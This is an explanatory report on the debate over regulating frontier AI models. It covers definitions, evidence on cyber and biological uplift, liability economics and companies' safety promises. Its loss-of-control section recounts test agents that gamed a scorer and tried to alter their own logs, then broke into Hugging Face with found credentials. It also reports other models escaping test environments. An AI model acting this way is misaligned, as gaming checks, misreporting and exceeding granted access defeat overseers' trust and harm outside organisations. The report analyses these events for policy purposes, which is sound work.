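# Arguments for and against regulating frontier AI models, and how expert assessments inform policymakers

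## What frontier AI models, regulation and expert assessments are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the newest versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since about 2023, governments have debated whether the companies that build them should have special legal duties. The European Union, California and New York have imposed some. The US federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary agreements, though several bills now before Congress would go much further. Officials can draw on scientific assessments, in which panels of experts report what the research shows. Several basic terms in this debate have more than one meaning, and some policy disagreements are about what a word covers.

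### The models and the companies that train them

General-purpose AI, such as the model behind ChatGPT, can perform many kinds of task, including writing, coding and analysis. A program that only plays chess is narrow AI. Some models are harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many tasks in biology. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, treated the AlphaFold models as narrow and considered it an open question how rules for frontier AI should handle such models.

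Engineers create a model by running a training process, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. The process adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs fit the training data and the goals set for it. Engineers often cannot predict what abilities the model will have, which is why so much of the policy debate concerns testing. Customers use an AI system, which combines a model with other components, such as a chat window or content filters. An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools and carry out long tasks with little human oversight.

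Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier." In the first, a frontier model is at or near the cutting edge, so the set of frontier models changes constantly. This meaning is more natural and more common. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven in May 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By December, newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken them. In the second meaning, a frontier model is any model above some level of danger, which is how a 2023 white paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues used the term. A model doesn't stop being frontier in this sense just because better ones appear.

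Laws need a criterion that officials can measure, so most use a compute threshold, which covers models whose training took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and California and New York use 10^26. A fixed threshold roughly identifies the most advanced models at first, but gradually stops doing so as more models pass it. Sexton cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold by June 2025 and that 357 will have done so by 2030. Most of those 357 will be far from the frontier in the first sense.

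A developer is the company or group that trains a model. Anthropic is the developer of Claude, while a law firm that builds a contract-checking tool on top of Claude is not. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include organisations that adapt or build on other people's models, which they call "downstream" developers. Very few companies are developers in the narrower sense, partly because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

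Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot are an example of open-weight models. (Open-source is a stricter label that also calls for releasing things like the code and training data.) Bengio and colleagues write that releasing weights benefits researchers and businesses, especially those with little money. They also write that the developer cannot recall a model after release, and that users can strip out its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring.

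An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after release. In one kind, the uplift study, researchers give two groups of people the same task. One group gets the model and the other gets only, for example, an internet connection. The difference in their results estimates how much the model helps. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so evaluations can miss a dangerous ability.

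A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published plan for which risks it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. These plans usually take an if-then form, in which the company applies a given protection before going further if a model reaches a given level of ability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. That year, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A framework is supposed to commit a company to this kind of response in advance.

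### What the strongest models can do in December 2026

The strongest models now do much of their work as agents. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more; Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in late 2025, described agents that could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour. The models have also gone from gold-medal scores on school-level olympiad problems to proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. By May 2026, Sexton reports, AI had written nearly all the code of two leading agent products, and Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting their latest models to selected organisations because they were so good at breaking into software. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) recounts that in early December the US National Security Agency called for immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards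 after the same two companies disclosed that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Control over these systems is imperfect. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. The models also still sometimes present invented facts as true.

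### What counts as regulation

Regulation means binding duties that the state enforces with penalties, whether or not a company agreed to them. California's SB 53 is an example. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that the governance of frontier AI had rested largely on voluntary commitments, which the law replaced with specific duties and penalties. Each large developer must publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. The National Law Review summarizes these as foreseeable risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies fall under the law.

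Regulation can be light, such as a duty to publish a plan, or heavy, such as licensing, which forbids an activity like releasing a model until an authority approves it. People who say they favour or oppose "regulating AI" often have only one of these kinds in mind.

On September 29, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, or their deputies, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment. It calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Staff monitor the models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. A regulator might well require the same controls, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino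 notes. President Trump called it "morally binding", which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads as a formal endorsement of industry self-regulation. The signatories have since agreed to hire their outside auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord itself gives nobody grounds to fine a company that misses that date.

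The federal government's review of new models before release is harder to classify. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that participation was voluntary and that the White House would show the details only to companies that might take part. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Hashim and colleagues similarly write that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Whether the review counts as regulation depends on what happens to a company that declines it. Outsiders cannot easily judge this while the framework is unpublished, and Conner could not establish even which models it covers.

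A technical standard is a written account of how to do something properly, usually produced by a specialist body. Toner and Fist mention ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Standards matter to regulation mostly because a legislature that wants to require "adequate security" needs somebody to have worked out what that involves. Toner and Fist thought that, for frontier AI in 2023, this work was well advanced on security but had barely begun on testing for dangerous abilities.

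Liability suits are backed by the state, because a court can make the loser pay. They differ from regulation in timing and in who starts the process. If an AI agent wrecks a hospital's records, the hospital can sue the developer afterwards, and a court decides whether the developer owes compensation. No official has told the developer beforehand which tests to run. Legislators can still affect how likely such a suit is to succeed. For example, the draft SAFE AI Act in the House of Representatives would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

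In a scientific assessment, appointed experts review existing research and judge what it shows, to inform decision-makers. The *International AI Safety Report* is an assessment of this kind that more than 100 experts helped produce. It makes no specific policy recommendations.

### The case for regulation in five premises

The full argument for regulation needs five premises. Advocates rarely set them all out at once, and critics often attack one part of the argument as if it were the whole.

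1. Frontier models can severely harm people other than their developers and users.
2. Company incentives, promises and liability will not reduce that risk enough.
3. Governments can reduce it further.
4. The gain from doing so exceeds the cost.
5. Acting now is better than waiting for firmer evidence.

If all five hold, governments should regulate frontier models now.

The first premise concerns an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those whose decisions cause it. The case for special rules would be much weaker if a model could harm only the company that trained it or customers who knew what they were buying. The second premise is that companies' reasons to be careful, though real, are not strong enough for the size of the risk. The third has to hold for governments with the staff and knowledge they have or could realistically get, and it can be false even if the danger is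 real and companies are neglecting it.

The fourth and fifth premises are easy to confuse. A rule can do more good than harm today and still be worth postponing, if another year of research would allow a much better rule and little would go wrong in the meantime. Acting early can entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this underlying problem the "evidence dilemma".

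Someone can reject any one of the five claims and accept the rest. A biologist might reject the first because they doubt that a chatbot adds much to what a determined attacker can already find. An economist might reject the second because they expect lawsuits and insurers to discipline the companies. People who have watched large firms capture their regulators tend to reject the third. Those most worried about losing ground to China usually object to the fourth, and a researcher who thinks current tests are too crude to write into law may object only to the fifth. Because these critics resist the same conclusion for different reasons, evidence that should persuade one may be irrelevant to another.

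The answers also depend on the rule. Requiring a company to publish its safety framework costs little and takes little work from officials, so the third and fourth premises are fairly easy to satisfy. Licensing costs companies far more and takes far more work from officials. Many people accept the argument for disclosure but reject it for licensing, which is consistent. The argument also doesn't apply to every harm from AI. Toner and Fist point out that discrimination by algorithms, disinformation and job losses do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, so rules aimed at the frontier would leave most of those problems unaddressed.

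Scientific assessments can inform some of these premises more than others. Research bears directly on whether models can cause severe harm and on how well particular safeguards work. The fourth premise also depends on how much innovation a society should give up for a given reduction in risk, which evidence alone cannot settle.

Some critics accept all five premises but object that ordinary regulation is too weak. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Others mainly object that regulation is too slow. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current federal bills, but they think its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

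## Whether frontier models pose risks severe enough for special rules

Hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, and many laws cover dangerous products. To justify extra rules for frontier models, advocates have to show that the models can help cause severe harm and that the harm depends on something particular to the most capable models. The evidence is now fairly strong for cyberattacks and more mixed for biological weapons. Agents acting against their developer's wishes were mostly a theoretical worry in 2023, but in July 2026 several hundred of them attacked another company.

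### The 2023 argument for targeted rules

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made the first full case for regulating these models separately. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, academics, and think-tank researchers. The models of 2023 did not yet seem to them able to cause severe harm to the public, so they based their argument on a forecast that later models might let a non-expert make a biological weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, spread highly persuasive disinformation or evade human control. They gave three reasons why existing rules, which mostly apply to particular uses of AI such as policing, would miss these dangers.

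One argument for special rules is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can improve suddenly, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also find further abilities after release, by giving a model new tools or training it further on specialised data, and nobody can test for everything. This has happened with hacking. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, said in December 2026 that the speed of progress had surprised it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed AISI's hardest hacking test on every attempt, but the newer GPT-6 Astra passed it in every completed run.

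Another reason is that developers struggle to keep people from misusing a model once it is released. Whether a piece of writing is marketing or propaganda depends on context the developer can't see, and users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do things its developer trained it to refuse. Safeguards have improved since 2023 but still fail. In experiments with mid-2025 models, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting biological information that could be misused (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). People can also undo precautions that developers take in training. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity,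 according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026).

The last reason is that capabilities spread quickly. Running a leading model costs far less than training one, so far more people can misuse a model than can build it. Models spread through open-weight release, theft and imitation. In 2023, rivals commonly matched a new result within one to two years. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model that year, and within a week users had posted them publicly. By late 2026, criminals were using cheap open models to help run cyberattacks.

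### Cyberattacks

The most direct evidence of real attacks comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On November 24, 2026, it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use programs in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses, try to exploit them and adjust when an attempt fails. Security professionals originally built such programs to test their clients' defences. Artex, one of these programs, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC found that these programs are faster and more thorough than human attackers working without them, and cheap to run on a large scale.

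This evidence is very recent. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still saw no corresponding rise in exploitation in early November, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026). Some of any rise in AI-assisted attacks may also come from criminals switching tools rather than from additional attacks. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

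In tests, stronger models have overcome better defences. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no login details and had to take administrative control of the research department's Windows systems without help. Both succeeded in every completed run, and AISI had never before seen a model do this much original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

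The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. No human defenders were watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. So the result doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended bank, but it does show that a model can now find an unplanned route through a hardened network for less than the price of a night in a hotel, a task that used to require a skilled team. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that such progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

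Criminals have mostly used cheap open models and resold access in real attacks, while frontier models passed the hardest test. Rules for new frontier models would therefore do little about the attacks of November 2026. They matter more for the attacks criminals could carry out once today's best abilities become cheap, which is the danger Anderljung and colleagues had in mind.

### Biological weapons

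Researchers measure biological risk mainly with uplift studies, which test how much AI helps people with relevant tasks. The early ones were reassuring. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain in accuracy over the internet alone. The think tank RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with AI and those made without it. More recent results depend on whether people do the work on a computer or in a laboratory.

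AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 people with little biology experience on problems from eight sets of tasks, including virology troubleshooting, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. The models often did even better alone, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them. But the study was small, and only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice questions.

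The benefit was much smaller in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked on tasks that together model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. Half could consult the leading models, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

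Because so few people finished, these figures are compatible with AI having a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. In an unplanned analysis that pooled data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range still included no effect. People with AI got further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

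Chan and colleagues conclude from studies like these that AI uplift is real but mainly affects digital work, and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier. The trial may understate today's risk. The models it used are well over a year old. People with some university training may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers, and an organised group can pool its members' skills. Robots could also replace some of the manual skill. In one set of experiments, a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. A later analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and argued that people overstate the hands-on barrier.

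A novice may still fail to follow accurate guidance, and nobody has published a newer laboratory trial on the scale of Hong's. An attacker would also have to produce the pathogen in quantity and release it. Research has not shown that frontier models let ordinary people make biological weapons, nor has it ruled this out.

### Loss of control and the attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal prototype, which was responsible for most of what followed. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Some of its problems may be impossible to solve. Researchers from the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research later spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying what the agents did, according to Axios'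 *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on July 8 an agent concluded that its problem had no legitimate solution and set up an unauthorised message board. More than 50 agents posted there within hours. They soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce the answer to any problem without solving it. But they mistakenly expected the automatic scorer to detect the cheating and fail them, so they put most of their effort into making the cheating look legitimate, including by trying to alter the logs of their own actions.

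The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent found login credentials and then found a way to make the company's server return unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of others were using this method. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, a database, internal credentials and some source code, as Dubach (2026) explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with any software it shipped.

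OpenAI didn't realise for about a week that its own agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

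The main facts are unusually well established because the investigators read about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. Large numbers of agents coordinated to do something their developer did not want, and broke into an outside company to do it. The investigators also found that the agents were targeting the scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Greenblatt notes that the investigation covered almost nothing outside July 7–13, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13.

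Dubach warns against reading too much into the episode, writing that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI", and asks readers to separate what the models did from what the system around them allowed. OpenAI was running the models without its usual product safeguards and with far larger budgets than customers get. Little in the episode resembles the classic fear of an AI system that tries to seize lasting power. But the agents caused this trouble while pursuing a goal as ordinary as a passing grade. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the episode a "major warning shot".

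Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

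### "AI as Normal Technology"

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offer the best-known alternative to this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. A new ability in a laboratory has little effect until companies build products around it and organisations change how they work, and organisations adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. This would give society time to notice problems and adapt.

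Narayanan and Kapoor also think the model is the wrong place to stop misuse. A marketer and a fraudster can both ask a model for the same persuasive email, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning defences such as filters, software patches and screening of DNA orders, which also work against attackers who don't use AI. They are also sceptical of loss of control, because an AI system that pursued its goals in absurdly literal ways would fail at ordinary tasks long before anyone trusted it with real power. They worry that limiting powerful models to a few companies would make society more fragile by creating single points of failure and leaving fewer defenders with good tools.

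Much of this is still true. The NCSC says that familiar precautions would stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, and its main recommendation in *Cyber chief* (2026) is to invest urgently in resilience. AI can also help defenders harden systems and detect threats, as AISI describes in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

The claim that slow adoption will protect people has less support. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because organisations cannot yet rely on autonomous defences. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to adopt AI carefully, but criminals don't need to, so slow adoption here widens the gap between attackers and defenders. In biology, resilience measures may themselves need constant upgrading. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents have outperformed the typical expert at getting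 dangerous DNA sequences past screening.

The Hugging Face attack is a bigger problem for the theory. The agents did their damage during internal testing, before any customer had adopted the prototype behind most of the attack. They got into Hugging Face with credentials they had found, so nobody had decided to trust them with access. They were not useless at ordinary work either, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol as a product. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the damage was limited and that better-secured systems would have limited it further. That reply supports resilience as a remedy more than it supports the expectation that dangerous behaviour will show up only where the stakes are low.

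### How much AI adds to existing dangers

Some critics accept that a model can help with dangerous tasks but ask how much more it helps than search engines, textbooks and existing hacking software. If the difference is small, special rules for models will prevent little harm. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the biological risk that general-purpose models add over internet search as only marginal, and identifies specialised biological tools as the greater danger. In cybersecurity, critics can point to the NCSC's finding that attackers are exploiting old weaknesses with tools they could already get.

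Comparing AI with the alternatives is the right test, but the evidence behind this objection is getting old. *Agentic Economies* relies on studies from 2023 and 2024. Zhang's results show that AI now adds a lot to what novices can do on a computer. The objection is still reasonable for physical laboratory work, at least until someone repeats Hong's trial with current models.

In cybersecurity, the speed and low cost of AI agents add to the risk. A small clinic with a forgotten password on an old server may have been safe for years because no skilled criminal would spend a week looking for it. An agent can find it in minutes and can search thousands of other clinics too. The comparison with search engines hardly applies to loss of control, since a search engine doesn't break into other companies on its own initiative.

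Critics have a stronger argument when they say that frontier rules would miss some of the most dangerous tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that examined 57 leading biological AI tools in detail and found that 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Many are narrow models, which Anderljung and colleagues excluded from their definition of frontier AI because they thought more targeted laws suited such models better.

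### Present harms

Others object that talk of catastrophe distracts from the people AI is already hurting. In a 2023 statement, the researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell pointed to exploited workers, the mass taking of people's data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They argued that regulators should hold companies responsible for their current practices. On this view, warnings about hypothetical future systems can help the companies by making their products sound more powerful and directing lawmakers to problems that have not happened yet.

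Anderljung and colleagues replied that frontier rules should be one part of a broader set of policies, and that governments should also deal urgently with the risks of existing systems. This answer is fair in principle, but legislatures have limited time, and a law about biological weapons doesn't help someone rejected by a biased hiring program. Whether attention to one problem reduces attention to the other is an empirical question. The incidents of 2026 don't settle it, but they have made it harder to describe the dangers of frontier models as hypothetical. Organisations in several sectors are now dealing with AI-assisted break-ins, and Hugging Face has already had to clean up after an attack by another company's agents.

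## Whether company incentives, voluntary promises and liability are enough

Frontier developers have reasons to be careful even without regulation, because they could lose customers, staff and large sums in court after a disaster. The second premise of the case for regulation is that these pressures are too weak for the size of the risk. Economic theory and studies of how well companies have kept their promises both give fairly good grounds for believing this. The record since the Hugging Face attack is more mixed. OpenAI has twice voluntarily paused some of its training, and Anthropic has published embarrassing facts about its own safeguards.

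### Why a company may spend too little on safety

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to trace the intrusion and clean up. Costs like these are externalities. A company that counts only its own likely losses will skip a precaution that costs it a dollar and saves other people ten. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave externalities as a reason for guardrails. They called self-regulation an important first step but doubted it would be enough.

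Competition further weakens developers' incentive to invest in safety. Suppose two developers would each like three more months to test their next model. If only one waits, its rival launches first and wins the customers, so both may launch early even though each would prefer that both wait. Safety work also uses computing power that could have gone into a better model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the attack adds about 20% in computing overhead.

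Company leaders describe the problem in much the same way. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought a pause might be hard to agree on. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later proposed limits for the whole industry, arguing that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. This argument is partly self-serving, since a company that would rather not slow down can always blame its rivals, but it is also what the theory predicts.

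Outsiders also cannot see most of what a developer knows about its models. If careful and careless companies can publish equally reassuring statements, customers cannot tell them apart, and being careful wins little business. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a company that described exactly how it guards its model weights would help thieves. Other secrecy is harder to judge. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. If Anthropic was right, publishing the evidence would have intensified the race between developers, but withholding it meant that readers had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

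### What liability can do

Liability is the traditional remedy for externalities, because a company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Liability works badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. The economist Steven Shavell named this the "judgment proof" problem in 1986.

If a developer worth $10 billion has models with a 0.5% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm, the expected harm is $2.5 billion a year. A safety measure that halves the chance would reduce expected harm by $1.25 billion a year, so society should want the firm to buy it even if it costs $500 million a year. But the firm can't lose more than the $10 billion it has. Its own expected loss is 0.5% of that, or $50 million a year, and the measure would save it only $25 million. A firm that cares only about profit therefore won't buy the measure.

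The measure lowers the yearly chance of disaster by a quarter of a percentage point, so it pays for itself only if the firm has at least $200 billion to lose. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has far more than that, but a start-up doesn't. The judgment proof problem is therefore worst for small developers, and for harms so large that they would bankrupt any company.

Even a developer rich enough to pay for a disaster may owe nothing under ordinary negligence law, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts do not yet consider the $500 million measure part of reasonable care, a company that skips it would not be liable, so buying it saves nothing. This is a realistic worry because the field has few settled standards. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A company able to pay the full $500 billion would then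 buy the measure, because doing so would save it $1.25 billion a year. The $10 billion firm would still not have enough financial reason to buy it, because it would save at most $25 million.

Compulsory insurance can make the measure worthwhile for the small firm. If the law required cover for the full $500 billion, a fair premium would be $2.5 billion a year without the measure and $1.25 billion with it, so the firm would have reason to spend $500 million on the measure. But the insurer would have to check that the measure was in place and working, and it would have no history of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the odds. Insurers would probably not cover so large a sum, either. With cover of $50 billion, the measure would cut the premium by only $125 million, which is still too little to justify its cost. And a firm worth $10 billion might be unable to afford a $2.5 billion premium,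 so full cover could work much like a ban on small developers.

Reputation can't add much to the firm's loss in the worst case, because the $10 billion already includes the value of that reputation. It matters more before anything goes wrong. The firm would break even on the measure if customers' preference for the safer model brought in another $475 million a year in profit. But customers would have to know that the measure existed and worked, and they usually can't.

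Lawsuits can still help, and they work best when the victim is identifiable, the cause is fairly clear and the company can pay. Families are filing more wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged suicide. These cases come much closer to meeting those conditions than an engineered pandemic would. Several bills in Congress would widen developers' liability, but a company worth $10 billion still could not pay $500 billion in damages.

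### How well companies have kept their promises

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in 2023, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities and protect their weights. By July 2024, 16 companies had signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on whether public evidence up to the end of 2024 showed it had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places and scored at least 60% each. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

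The study by Wang and colleagues shows that outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, and the commitments included no mechanism for checking. This does not mean that the companies broke the other half. The study gave no credit where it found no public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. Security teams have good reasons to keep quiet, and some signatories have few weights to protect because they largely do not develop models. On the other hand, the scoring relied on companies' own documents, so a company could get full marks for describing a practice that it carries out badly.

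At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies made more demanding promises. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had published no framework by late 2025.

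Existing safety frameworks commit companies to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The researchers acknowledge that this is a harsh standard for a young field. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science doesn't fully explain the low scores.

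The frameworks' vague wording is a bigger problem than their scores. Most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, so a company can skip these steps without clearly breaking its promise. It is also often unclear who makes the final decision. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that even when a framework is specific, outsiders often can't tell whether the company follows it.

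The newest ratings come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent AI from threatening humanity's existence.

These grades partly measure agreement with the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. One finding depends much less on the panel's preferences. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some had made pausing depend on what competitors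 do. This is roughly what one would expect from companies competing with each other. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the weakened pledges as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI then paused some training without waiting for its rivals. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

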